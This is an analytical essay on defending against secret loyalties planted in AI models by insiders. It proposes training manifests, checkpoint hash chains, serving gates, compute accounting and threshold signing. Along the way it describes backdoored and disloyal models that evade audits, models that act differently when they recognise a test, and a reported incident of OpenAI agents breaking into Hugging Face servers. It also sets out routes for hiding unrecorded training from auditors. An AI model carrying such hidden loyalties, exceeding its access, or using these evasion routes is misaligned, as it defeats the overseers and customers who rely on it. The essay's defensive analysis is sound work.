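Executives who use AI agents to plant a loyalty have to tell the agents what to do, in more or less ordinary language and in enough detail to direct the work. Sceptics would therefore watch the instructions people give the agents. People write far less than the agents produce, and their requests are easier to understand than the work of a model that may be more capable than its overseers.

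But this monitor is another log run by employees, so the four-step argument applies to it too. An executive could ask for an unmonitored account, and someone would need the authority to refuse and to read the chief executive's messages. Finding enough human readers is also difficult. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. A monitor limited to human instructions would have less to read, but if another model does most of the reading, that model has to be trustworthy too.

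Comparing models from different companies avoids some of this because it does not need the suspect's cooperation. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government could buy models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and have its staff use each model to check the others' work. A single principal is unlikely to have compromised all three companies, so two of the models should be free of any particular loyalty. However, the checking models may miss a subtle flaw if one company's models are far more capable than the others. Models also disagree for innocent reasons, which would cause false alarms. And the method protects customers who buy several models, but does nothing about an executive who uses a loyal model inside the company, perhaps to train its successor.

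Sceptics would also test each model for loyalty to a short list of likely principals, such as the leaders of AI companies and senior officials in a few governments. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends placing the model in situations where a principal's interests are at stake and comparing its behaviour with matched controls. For example, a tester might ask for advice on a regulation that would hurt one executive's company, then repeat the question with a similar company in its place. The tester would then need to explain any consistent difference between the answers.

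Grok 4 shows why such tests appeal to people who doubt records. In July 2025, it turned out to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own, knew that xAI had made it, and searched for what the company or Musk had said. If so, nobody had planted the behaviour, and an auditor could have read a complete training record without finding an inserted file. A test with Musk's name on the list could have exposed the behaviour directly.

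The list has to contain the right name, though. Adding every employee with access to training could expand it from dozens of names to hundreds or thousands. The research agenda warns that models may recognise a test and behave differently, and a loyalty triggered by a password may not appear at all. Even when auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiment knew the principal's name, their best technique usually failed. The company's staff would also be testing for loyalty to their boss, so outsiders should run at least some of the tests.

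### Whether staff would report

Even if an executive overrides a control, colleagues who saw it happen can report it. Sceptics would therefore spend money on protecting employees who report tampering, through secure channels to people outside the company, legal help, and penalties for retaliation. This works only if employees expect the protection to hold, and a dispute at OpenAI has given them reason to wonder whether it would.

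OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public on 1 October 2026. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons.

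The researchers give a different account. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact. He says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. Wang says she was told it was because she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that Wang had permission for recruiting work and that the IT department failed to remove the access when she asked. They say that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable. The letter says he consulted his managers and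 removed sensitive details before sharing material.

Outsiders cannot settle which account is right without OpenAI's evidence. None of the three says they lost their job for reporting a tampered model, so the case is only indirect evidence of what would happen to someone who reported one. It may still affect what other employees expect. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed. If OpenAI's account is correct, employees who follow the rules have much less to fear, but they can't verify this while the company withholds the details. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that at the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers. Nolan (2026) makes the wider point in *OpenAI's safety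 firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

Records would still be necessary if employees had better protection. An employee who reports tampering without documents has only their word against an executive's. With a committed manifest, the same employee could name the run and the file missing from it, and the company could not rebut them with altered records. Protecting employees also doesn't help if the only witnesses were AI agents. The clear written rules the letter requests on how staff may work with outside safety organisations would help with records too, because an auditor needs employees who know what they are allowed to disclose.

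### Zero trust and deterrence

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that developers adopt zero-trust governance for access to the training pipeline, "including for executives". Zero trust is a network security principle that requires every request to be verified, whatever the position of the person making it. A chief executive who wanted to add a dataset would need the same approvals as an intern, and the request would be logged in the same way. The chief executive would also have to justify any claimed business need to people with the authority to refuse.

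Sceptics can answer that the executives who adopt such a policy can also suspend it. That is true, but a company can adopt the policy before anybody has a reason to abuse it, and arrange for outsiders to learn of any suspension. An executive who then suspends it attracts the attention they wanted to avoid. On this view, a record only has to make tampering too risky for a sensible person to try, even if it remains possible.

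A simple calculation shows how much risk that takes. Let *G* be what the executive gains if the tampering stays hidden, *L* what they lose if somebody exposes it, and *q* the chance of exposure. Tampering pays on average only if

(1 − q) × G > q × L

so the record deters an executive who reasons this way when

q > G / (G + L)

A chance of exposure just over 10% is enough to deter a leader who would lose nine times as much from exposure as they would gain from success, but the chance has to be above 90% if the gain would be nine times the loss.

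A record can raise *q* by outlasting the executive's control of the company, since a successor or a court could open it years later. It can also force the executive to involve more people. If five accomplices each have an independent 10% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is 41%. AI agents that do the work without reporting it would lower that chance.

The size of *L* depends partly on the law, which is unsettled. Banerjee and Aarne say that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. They expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in other cases, but know of no test of whether it covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model. An executive who could authorise their own access would presumably be particularly hard to convict. Clearer law would make even a modest chance of exposure a stronger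 deterrent.

Deterrence is weakest in the situation that worries Banerjee and Aarne most, when a company's AI has suddenly become far more capable. An executive could then gain enormously from a loyal model, and one who succeeded might have enough power to escape punishment, which would also reduce *L*. A log with moderate odds of exposing tampering could deter an engineer, or an executive seeking an ordinary commercial advantage. Exposure would have to be close to certain, and come before the model was in use, to deter someone seeking lasting power. A log controlled by the executive's own staff is unlikely to achieve that.

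## Can training take place outside the record?

A log of one training run, even an accurate one, contains nothing about a second run. A company could record run RL-07 in full and let auditors replay every step while somebody fine-tuned a copy of the same model on a server in another building. This is the first problem on which people who would record everything disagree with people who distrust records.

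An auditor who has little hope of finding a small unrecorded training run may still be able to prevent anyone from using the weights it produces. Those weights do harm only if somebody serves them to customers, trains the next official model from them, or lets them write data or code.

Training can escape a record in four ways:

- Somebody trains the official model further after the last entry in its log.
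- Somebody replaces the finished weights with different ones.
- Somebody carries out an undeclared run on other machines.
- A model with no record of its own generates data for a run that has one.

### A chain of hashes back to the base model

The control for late training is an unbroken chain of checkpoint hashes. Each manifest names the checkpoint a stage started from and the checkpoint it produced, and the two ends have to meet:

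hash of deployed weights = output of the last stage

parent of each stage = output of the stage before it

The auditor starts from the model that customers use and works back to the base model from pre-training. If somebody trained the model for another hour after the last entry, the deployed weights have a hash that no manifest lists. The 25 undeclared steps in the worked manifest broke the chain this way.

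A hash catches changes that tests of the model would miss. Banerjee and Aarne give direct edits to the weights a low priority because crude edits leave detectable traces. Deleted weights show up as zeros, and random noise makes the model's error jump above the value logged with the checkpoint. Careful fine-tuning leaves neither of these traces. Lamerton and Roger's disloyal models behaved almost exactly like the originals in everyday conversation, but their hashes would have been completely different.

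Honest companies will also break the chain unless they record routine changes to the weights. Before serving a model, a company may compress its weights to a lower precision, merge LoRA matrices into them or split them across machines, and each of these operations changes the hash. Each conversion therefore needs its own entry, with the hash of the program that performed it. Most conversions give the same result every time, so an auditor can repeat one and compare the results. If a company averages the weights of several runs into one model, the manifest has to list several parents, each with its own chain.

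The deployed hash also has to cover everything that affects the model's behavior. A server can load a small LoRA file alongside unchanged base weights, and Forethought counts a change to either the prompt or the weights as a swap. Grok's weights could have matched a log during both of its prompt incidents.

If somebody copies a checkpoint and trains the copy without logging it, the official model's chain stays intact. The chain is useful against the copy only when somebody tries to substitute the copy for the official model.

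### Servers that refuse unlogged weights

Regularly comparing serving hashes with approved ones, as Banerjee and Aarne describe, would detect a swapped model after the fact. In a stricter arrangement, the serving machine hashes the weights, adapters and prompt before it loads anything, and starts only if it finds a matching entry with valid signatures in the append-only log. Hashing the largest model that Meiklejohn and colleagues tried took about half an hour, so a company would do this when a server loads a model, then lock the files against changes.

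A training record needs approved software that rejects unapproved weights, whereas cloud providers already offer a way to keep approved weights from reaching unapproved software. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a "model-key gate", which makes encrypted weights readable only inside approved software that the hardware has measured. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out the same principle for AI companies that run models on other people's servers.

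A company has reason both to reject unlogged weights and to encrypt the logged ones. Rejecting unlogged weights deals with the swap. Encrypting the logged ones makes it harder to start a private branch, because someone who copies an encrypted checkpoint can't train it without the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may want to isolate its weights from the start of pre-training, so that even the owner has no direct access to them. Their design covers only running models, not training them. They also warn that insecure backups could defeat it. A single readable backup would be enough to start a private branch.

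Both gates depend on trusting whoever can change the list of approved models or the software that checks it. Attestation can show outsiders which software a server runs, but this helps them little unless they can refuse to deal with the server.

### Private Cloud Compute

Apple has built a service in which the users' devices do the refusing. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple introduced the service in 2024 to keep those requests private, even from its own staff, and it works in four steps:

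1. Apple publishes the hash of every production software release in an append-only log.
2. Each server attests to the software it is running.
3. The user's device looks for that software in the log.
4. The device encrypts its request so that only servers with logged software can read it.

If Apple installed a modified release without logging it, the servers would still run, but no properly working device would send them anything they could read. If Apple logged the release, outside researchers could examine it, since Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days and pays for important findings. Browsers put similar pressure on website owners by rejecting unlogged certificates.

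Two other features matter for model swaps. The servers have no remote shell, so an administrator cannot load extra code during an emergency and leave it there. A third-party relay also hides the user's network address, and the routing information leaves out the user's identity. Apple concealed these details so that an attacker who had compromised one server couldn't steer a chosen person's requests to it. The same precaution would help against the model equivalent of a split view, in which a company served the audited model to auditors and a different one to a particular ministry.

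Apple's protections against physical attacks also go further than the chip makers' guarantees. The company photographs server components at high resolution before sealing each machine, fits a tamper switch, and checks the hardware again on arrival. An outside observer monitors the process.

An AI company could copy much of this by logging the hash of each model next to the hash of its serving software. A customer's program would then send prompts only to servers that attest to a logged model. An executive who wanted to swap the model would have to log the replacement, and an auditor would see an entry that has no manifest.

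Apple's system is an imperfect model for AI companies. Apple can let anyone inspect its software, while an AI company would show its weights only to chosen auditors. Many people also use chatbots through a web page that the AI company supplies, so the company would control the software that is supposed to check it. Large customers could run independent checking programs, and a government department that buys AI services could insist on one. Apple writes the software on both its servers and its devices, so the public has to rely on researchers who study the devices to confirm that they do refuse.

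Apple's log also does not record how models were trained. The servers protect model files against changes in the same way as code, but a model with a secret loyalty would still pass that check. Software attestation has the same limit. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that the intended program may contain a backdoor. The logged hash therefore has to lead to a manifest that somebody reads.

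Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2026, suggests that a company no longer needs its own chips to do this. It announced an extension to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA's AI chips and Intel processors. Apple and Google keep an append-only ledger of the hardware involved, and the attestation relies on at least two independent vendors wherever a compromised component could leak user data. Apple said that the protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview, so the announcement is better evidence that the design can move to ordinary AI hardware than that it was already complete there. Google's own comparable service started with fewer protections. An external auditor validated the design of its first release, which is useful but doesn't enable a phone to reject a server, and Google planned to add further attestation later.

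### Counting the chip-hours

Serving controls do not detect undeclared training runs. Auditors try to find these runs through compute accounting, which means comparing the work a company declares with the capacity of its known machines. If the capacity far exceeds what the declared work could have used, the auditor asks the company to account for the rest.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for governments to enforce rules on very large training runs. Chips occasionally save evidence of what they are training, companies keep transcripts that explain the evidence, and a registry tracks who owns each chip to prevent hidden stockpiles. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work happened as described, confirming that it followed the rules, ruling out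 undeclared work on known machines, and ruling out hidden machines. A violator will try to evade whichever check is weakest. Manifests and replay checks help with declared work, so where these work well, an insider has a strong reason to train undeclared on known machines or to use hidden ones.

Chips have no simple meter for useful calculations. One of the methods Baker and colleagues describe therefore estimates how long the declared work should have taken:

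chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Take a company with 100,000 chips. In a 30-day month they provide

100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million chip-hours

Suppose each chip can do 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, roughly the peak of NVIDIA's H100, and the company declares 1.296 × 10^26 operations. If the auditor assumes 50% utilisation, the declared work accounts for all 72 million chip-hours. If the company achieved 51%, the work took only 70.6 million, leaving 1.4 million chip-hours unexplained.

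Now add an undeclared fine-tuning run of 1,000 chip-hours. It takes up

1,000 ÷ 72,000,000 = 0.0014%

of the month's capacity. The auditor's error of one percentage point in utilisation would cover about 1,400 such runs. Real errors could easily be larger. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware, and that Meta's throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day when it trained Llama 3. One per cent of this company's capacity is 720 fine-tuning runs.

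A run of 1,000 chip-hours is also more than enough to train a narrow loyalty into a model. Training a 32-billion-parameter model once on Lamerton and Roger's 60,237 conversations would take about six chip-hours at 50% utilisation, if a conversation averages 1,000 tokens and each token needs the usual six operations per parameter. A frontier model would need more, but the total would still be too small to notice in the monthly figure.

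These limits are consistent with what the proposals set out to do. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as thousands of chips working for months. They say a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data would fall within their scope, but a rule about 100% might not, because a small amount of computing could violate it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses thresholds of pre-training compute as a proxy for dangerous development. Shavit says his framework does not cover small-scale training, and he names fine-tuning of existing large models as something outside it that could cause serious harm. Anyone who cites compute accounting as a safeguard against off-record post-training is therefore relying on it for a purpose its designers excluded.

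### Finer-grained checks on known machines

An auditor can do better by accounting for each server separately. If the 1,000 chip-hours came from eight chips in one server, they kept it busy for 125 hours. That would be invisible in the company's monthly total, but a ledger for that server would show more than five days of use with no job attached. Baker and colleagues suggest metering each server's electricity supply, which could show whether its chips were busy. A company's scheduling software can record which job was using them.

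The insider then has to disguise the run as something legitimate, such as an evaluation. Baker and colleagues would compare each job's power use with the pattern expected from its description, though they admit that someone might be able to imitate that pattern. A company can also require every job to write its output checkpoints to storage that automatically hashes and logs them. New weights from a job labeled as an evaluation would then be a reason to investigate.

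Shavit's proposal for chip evidence is more promising here than his totals, because it identifies weights and does not measure quantities. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would save a hash of the part of the model in its memory. The company would have to explain each hash with a recorded run. At the rate he uses in his examples, one every ten days per chip on average, the eight chips would save about four hashes during the 125 hours:

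8 × (125 ÷ 24) × 0.1 ≈ 4.2

The chance that the run's chips saved no hashes is about 1.5%. If every chip sent its hashes to a server that the auditor trusts, even this small run would probably leave a hash that matched nothing in the log. If the auditor instead had to inspect 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in person, chosen at random, the chance of finding one of those hashes would be about 3%. GPT-3's training run was about 87 times larger, and Shavit calculates that catching a run of that size with 90% probability would take about 24,300 inspections a year at a company of this size.

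The proposal therefore depends heavily on the chips' reports, which Shavit doubts anyone can fully trust when the suspect has unlimited physical access to the chips. His proposal includes inspections, partly to look for tampering. He also expects to exempt some chips, since the software cannot yet reliably distinguish model training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation.

Baker and colleagues go further and describe chips that must sign a certificate for every job. This would come closest to a complete record of small runs on known machines. They consider current AI chips, and probably the next generation, too insecure for this, and note that fixing the problem could mean replacing millions of chips.

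### Machines nobody has declared

Someone could run eight chips outside a data centre, rent them, or use hardware sold before any registry existed. Shavit notes that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in circulation in 2023, and that many lacked the security features his proposal requires and some were impossible for governments to locate. He rejects on ethical grounds monitoring personal computers to close the remaining gap.

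The better remedy is to prevent the weights from leaving the company. A person with rented chips and no copy of the company's model can fine-tune an open-weight model, but cannot produce a disloyal version of the official one. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting frontier weights so that only other monitored chips can decrypt them. An undeclared run on the official model would then have to use machines that an auditor can watch. If a copy had already left, the company would have to rely on its serving controls to keep the altered version from being deployed.

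### Data from a model with no record

A company can exploit the remaining gap without an extra training run on the official model. It can have an unrecorded model generate several thousand answers and add them to a fine-tuning dataset, and every hash in the resulting manifest will be correct. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with the answers, because subliminal learning can pass on the unrecorded model's traits through data that seems unrelated to them.

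The worked manifest handles this by recording the generator's name, SFT-05, and its hash, and the data pipeline can enforce the rule by rejecting synthetic data whose generator has no manifest. Baker and colleagues would ask a company to show where a random sample of its data came from, which for synthetic data means providing the program that generated it. They add that the program may need an audit too, since it could have been designed maliciously. Tracing a generator built inside the company leads back along another chain of checkpoints, but if the generator is another company's model, the chain ends at the supplier. In that case the manifest can record the model's name, the date and the prompts, and should mark the rest as unverified.

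The rule catches a missing generator only if the data is labelled honestly. An insider could claim that a model's answers were written by people. Such a claim is harder to sustain if contractors sign their deliveries and auditors can sample their drafts and payment records. Even then, the label could be false, because a contractor may have used an unrecorded model without telling anyone.

### Models that never leave the company

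Most of these controls cover the public product. Private Cloud Compute relies on customers' devices, so it doesn't carry over to an internal model, which has no customers. Baker and colleagues list unsafe research uses among the things an inspector would miss by testing only public AI products. Forethought's Plan B is likewise meant to prevent swaps of "widely deployed" models.

Forethought's account of the danger, however, is mostly about internal use. A secretly loyal model that does a company's AI research could pass its loyalty on to its successors by tampering with their training. This could happen before the company released anything, and while every customer-facing server was still running exactly the weights in the log.

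A company would find it hard to apply the same gate internally, because researchers create and test new checkpoints all day. It could instead log every checkpoint automatically and tie a model's permissions to its record. A checkpoint without a full manifest could run in an isolated test environment. Only a model with an unbroken, audited chain could edit training code, write training data or grade another model's work. Network-level monitoring could help enforce these limits, since it doesn't need a customer to do the checking. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* presents a design, not yet implemented, for devices that would tie each of a model's calculations to a particular machine and time, and could confirm that only approved models were running.

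| Control | Effect on off-record training | Internal models |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint chain | Makes it visible when somebody hashes the altered model | Covered if the company logs them |
| Servers that refuse unlogged weights | Block the altered model and expose the attempt | Covered only on servers with the check |
| Customers' devices that refuse unlogged servers | Do the same without relying on the company's staff | Not covered |
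| Total compute accounting | Narrows it to runs too small to notice | Covered for very large runs |
| Ledger for each server | Exposes unexplained use of known machines, but not a false job description | Covered |
| Weight hashes reported by chips | Could expose even small runs on chips with trustworthy software | Covered |
| Encrypted weights | Narrow it to machines that can decrypt them | Covered |
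| Manifest for each data generator | Exposes an unrecorded generator if the data's label is honest | Covered if their outputs enter a recorded run |

The size of the training run is a good guide for a company deciding which safeguards to adopt first. The checkpoint chain and the serving check work equally well for runs of six chip-hours and six million, while compute totals fail at the small scale that post-training needs. An internal gate would give researchers less freedom, but it protects the route by which one altered model could affect all the later ones.

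## Who holds the keys, and who could override the log?

Serving gates admit a model when its log entry has valid signatures, so they can't stop anyone who can produce those signatures. In the simplest arrangement, the company keeps its private signing key in a file on its own servers. Anyone who can read the file can copy the key and use it to make signatures that nobody can distinguish from genuine ones.

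The usual improvement is to keep the signing key in a hardware security module, a sealed device that generates the key, signs on request and never releases it. This prevents theft, but the company's administrators still decide whose requests the device accepts, and anyone who can get it to sign a false manifest does not need to steal the key.

Threshold signing spreads the power over several people. In a three-of-five scheme, five people each hold a share of the key, and any three of them can sign. The shares can be points on a curve:

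y = s + ax + bx²

Here *s* is the key, *a* and *b* are random numbers, and each holder gets one point on the curve. Three points determine the curve and therefore the key. Any two points fit a curve for every possible value of *s*, so two holders who pool their shares learn nothing about the key. To sign, each holder uses a share to calculate part of a signature, and the parts combine into a complete signature without anyone assembling the key.

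A log could instead require ordinary signatures from any three of five listed keys. These take a little more space than a threshold signature, but they show which three people signed, which an investigator would want to know and a threshold signature normally hides.

One of the key holders could also work outside the company. Alternatively, an outside organisation could keep the whole log while several independent cosigners check that entries have only been added. In the table, the company keeps the log in the first four arrangements. In the fourth, no version of the log is valid without the outside holder's signature.

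| Arrangement | Who could alter old entries | Who could admit a false entry | Who could omit an entry | Who could stop the log | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-held key | Anyone with the key and write access | Anyone with the key | Whoever submits entries | The company | Alterations only if they kept an earlier root; a halt only if they expect regular updates |
| Key in secure hardware run by the company | The administrators | The administrators | Whoever submits entries | The administrators | As above |
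| Three-of-five signing inside the company | Three holders with the log's administrator | Three holders, or someone who deceives them | Whoever submits entries | Three holders, or the log's administrator | As above |
| Threshold signing with a compulsory outside holder | The company, only with the outside holder's help | The company, if it deceives or persuades the outside holder | Whoever submits entries | The company or the outside holder | The outside holder would notice alterations and halts, but could miss false or missing entries |
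| Outside log with cosigners | The log's keeper, only with enough dishonest cosigners | The company | The company, or the log's keeper | The company, the keeper, or enough cosigners | Alterations and halts, yes; false or missing entries, not from the log alone |

Who holds the keys and who runs the log make little difference to the risk of omission, because leaving a file out requires no signature. Omitted files have to be detected through replay checks, storage logs and the chain of checkpoints. Involving outsiders helps most with protecting old entries, because a company that runs its own log and holds its own keys can rewrite them at any time.

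### Three keys out of five

If *t* of *n* key holders must sign, anyone who controls *t* of them can approve whatever they like, and anyone who controls *n* − *t* + 1 can block everything. For example, if a company requires signatures from any three of its data lead, training lead, safety lead, security engineer and chief lawyer, anyone who controls three of them can do both.

If executives control two holders, they can neither sign nor block anything on their own, but they need only one more holder. If each of the other three has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving something, out of fear or carelessness, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Executives who controlled nobody would need at least three of the five holders to lapse, which has a probability of about 0.9%.

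With three of the five key holders on their side, the executives can sign a false manifest and refuse to sign a true one. The other two holders can object, but they can't stop the entry or make one of their own. Having a fourth holder on their side gives the executives no more signing power, but it leaves only one holder who might object.

Even if that fifth person were an outsider, the executives could still get their signature by asking only the other four, and the outsider might never hear of the request. The outsider's signature therefore has to be compulsory, so that executives who controlled all four insiders still couldn't sign without it. The signing system should also send every request to all five holders.

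Raising the threshold makes the log easier to stop. Under a four-of-five rule, two holders can block it, and under a five-of-five rule, one lost key ends it. Companies keep recovery procedures for lost keys, and whoever can start a recovery has more power than any single holder. Recovery should also require the outside holder's consent and leave an entry in the log.

The 10% figure generously assumes that the holders are independent. If five holders have the same boss, that boss can give them all the same instruction at once.

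### What a signature leaves open

A signature shows that somebody used a key to approve a particular file, but the file can still contain a false statement. In the worked manifest, the data lead and the security engineer approved 5,000 example answers from a contractor. If an unrecorded model wrote those answers, both people approved a false description in good faith, and their signatures are still valid.

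A key holder who sees only a Merkle root is approving a 32-byte hash without seeing the data it represents, so each holder needs a specific check to complete before signing. The data lead might recalculate the root from the files and read a sample. The security engineer might compare the manifest with the storage log, and the outside holder might confirm that the chain of checkpoints has no gap. Each signature then means at least that a named person vouched for a particular fact. Meiklejohn and colleagues make a similar point about website certificates, where the issuer's signature is evidence it cannot later disown.

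Executives may not need to hold keys if they control the people and machines around the keys. An executive who replaces three of the five keyholders over a year gains control of the log, though each change looks like ordinary staffing. An executive can also, without breaking any rule, cut the security budget until one engineer has to approve forty manifests a day, and those approvals soon provide little assurance.

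Administrator accounts are a more direct route. Sigstore's short-lived keys, for example, are only as safe as the signer's account. If the company runs its own account system, an administrator who can reset the security engineer's password can sign as the security engineer. Stolen credentials are also fairly common. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. An administrator who controls the engineer's computer could also make it display one manifest and submit another for signing.

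The remedies are to give holders separate signing devices that the company's administrators cannot manage, and to record every change to the list of holders in a log entry that needs the outside signature. A log of key use also helps, because holders can check it for signatures they never made. In Sigsum, another signing system that Meiklejohn and colleagues describe, users manage their own keys and record their signatures in a transparency log.

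The multi-person approval that Banerjee and Aarne recommend could also cover administrator rights. They suggest separating the teams that build different data filters, so that no single insider understands the whole pipeline. They acknowledge that this gives more power to the few people who do know the whole pipeline, a drawback that applies to key holders too.

### Certificate Transparency

The web had a similar problem in 2011. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the server presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to that site. Browsers trusted many authorities, and any of them could sign a certificate for any site.

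An intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. Somebody used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, most of them in Iran. DigiNotar kept its keys in secure hardware, but the intruder controlled the servers that sent it signing requests, so the hardware signed the false certificates. The company discovered the break-in but didn't disclose it for weeks. The public found out after a user in Iran saw a warning in Chrome, which had its own list of Google's real keys. Browsers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt.

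According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, this attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs of website certificates. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested and hold the issuing authority to account. The researchers stress that the system does not prevent an authority from issuing a bad certificate, and does not guarantee that a logged certificate is good.

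In 2015, Google found through the logs that Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued certificates for Google's domains that Google had not requested. Symantec blamed internal testing. After further problems emerged, the main browsers phased out their trust in Symantec's certificates, finishing in 2018.

Google could recognise a false entry because it knew which certificates it had ordered. Nobody is in quite that position with a training record. A contractor could check that its delivery appears with the right root, and an approver could check that every approval in their name is real, so both should be notified of entries that name them. But neither would recognise a poisoned dataset that belonged to somebody else.

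The certificate logs also issue receipts, and an AI log could do the same. When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed receipt promising to include it within a fixed time, typically a day. If the entry never appears, the receipt proves that the log's keeper failed to include it. A training system that collected receipts could show that the keeper had dropped a manifest, but not that the company had failed to submit one.

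### Split views and cosigners

Suppose a company's log has 900 entries. The company shows its own security team a version in which entry 901 is a manifest that lists a suspicious file, and shows a regulator a version in which entry 901 is a harmless manifest. Both versions extend the same 900 entries, so both pass a consistency proof, and both have valid signatures. As long as the company keeps showing each party the same version, neither will notice anything wrong unless they compare roots.

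Cosigners make that comparison routine. Each one stores the last state of the log that it signed and, when the log grows, checks a consistency proof against that state before signing again. An honest cosigner that has signed one version of entry 901 will refuse to sign the other. Auditors accept a root only if enough cosigners have signed it.

How many is enough depends on how many might be dishonest. If there are *n* cosigners and auditors require *q* signatures, two conflicting versions need 2*q* signatures between them. Honest cosigners sign only one version each, so the fraud needs at least

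2q − n

dishonest ones. With five cosigners and a requirement of three, a single dishonest cosigner could be enough. With a requirement of four, it would take three. The price is that any two cosigners who go offline can then stop the log.

Publishing each root widely has a similar effect, because a company that has printed one root in a newspaper can't easily show a regulator a different one. Surety, a company founded by Haber and Stornetta, began printing a weekly hash in the *New York Times* in 1995. A company could still show different people different versions between publications, so a log needs cosigners for day-to-day checks even if the company also publishes its roots.

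For website certificates, researchers proposed that browsers swap the log states they had seen, but those states can reveal which websites a person visits, and the practice never became widespread. As a compromise, Chrome requires receipts from logs run by at least two organisations, so that one dishonest operator cannot hide a certificate alone. Sigsum and other newer logs have used cosigners from the start.

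### Who would play the browsers' part?

For its first few years, Certificate Transparency was mostly voluntary, and a certificate authority could hide a certificate by not logging it. Chrome began requiring logging for all newly issued certificates at the end of April 2018, Apple followed later that year, and Firefox did so in 2025. Most users' browsers now show a warning page when they encounter an unlogged certificate.

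Software publishers tend not to sign their work unless they have to. Hugging Face lets publishers sign the changes they make to models, but Meiklejohn and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of the models on the site use this. The Python Package Index, the main library of Python software, also offered optional signatures. Few people used them, many of the signatures could not be verified, and the maintainers eventually dropped the feature. Maven Central, a library for Java, instead made signatures a condition of publishing.

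AI has no equivalent of the browser, a program that almost everybody uses and the company under suspicion doesn't write. Cloud providers come fairly close, because they run the servers for many models and could refuse to load unlogged weights. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested in companies whose models they host, which gives them a reason to be lenient. For open-weight models, Hugging Face could require a manifest, as Maven Central requires a signature. Large customers could use the independent checking programs described earlier.

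Symantec's case suggests that enforcement gets harder as the offender gets bigger. Browsers dropped DigiNotar almost at once but took more than a year to drop Symantec, because so many websites depended on it. A government that ran its services on one company's models would have the same problem. It would be easier to reject one model version and go back to the last one with a valid record than to drop the company, so customers should keep that older version available.

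None of these enforcers would see a model that the company uses only internally. For such a model, the outside signature has to provide the enforcement that a browser otherwise would, so it matters who holds the key.

### Who could be the outside party?

Cosigning and approving are separate jobs. A cosigner needs a small server and sees only hashes, so a university, a newspaper or a rival company could be one. Anyone who approves manifests has to understand training and see the files. Until recently, no outsider had that kind of access to a leading AI company.

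Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that the company had started giving a team from METR access like an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes the publishing terms. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can, however, require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

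These terms don't cover everything METR does at Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out three weeks later, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on evidence readers could not see.

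OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks on site from early December. OpenAI approves each staff member, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of any non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish which requests OpenAI turned down. Its full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

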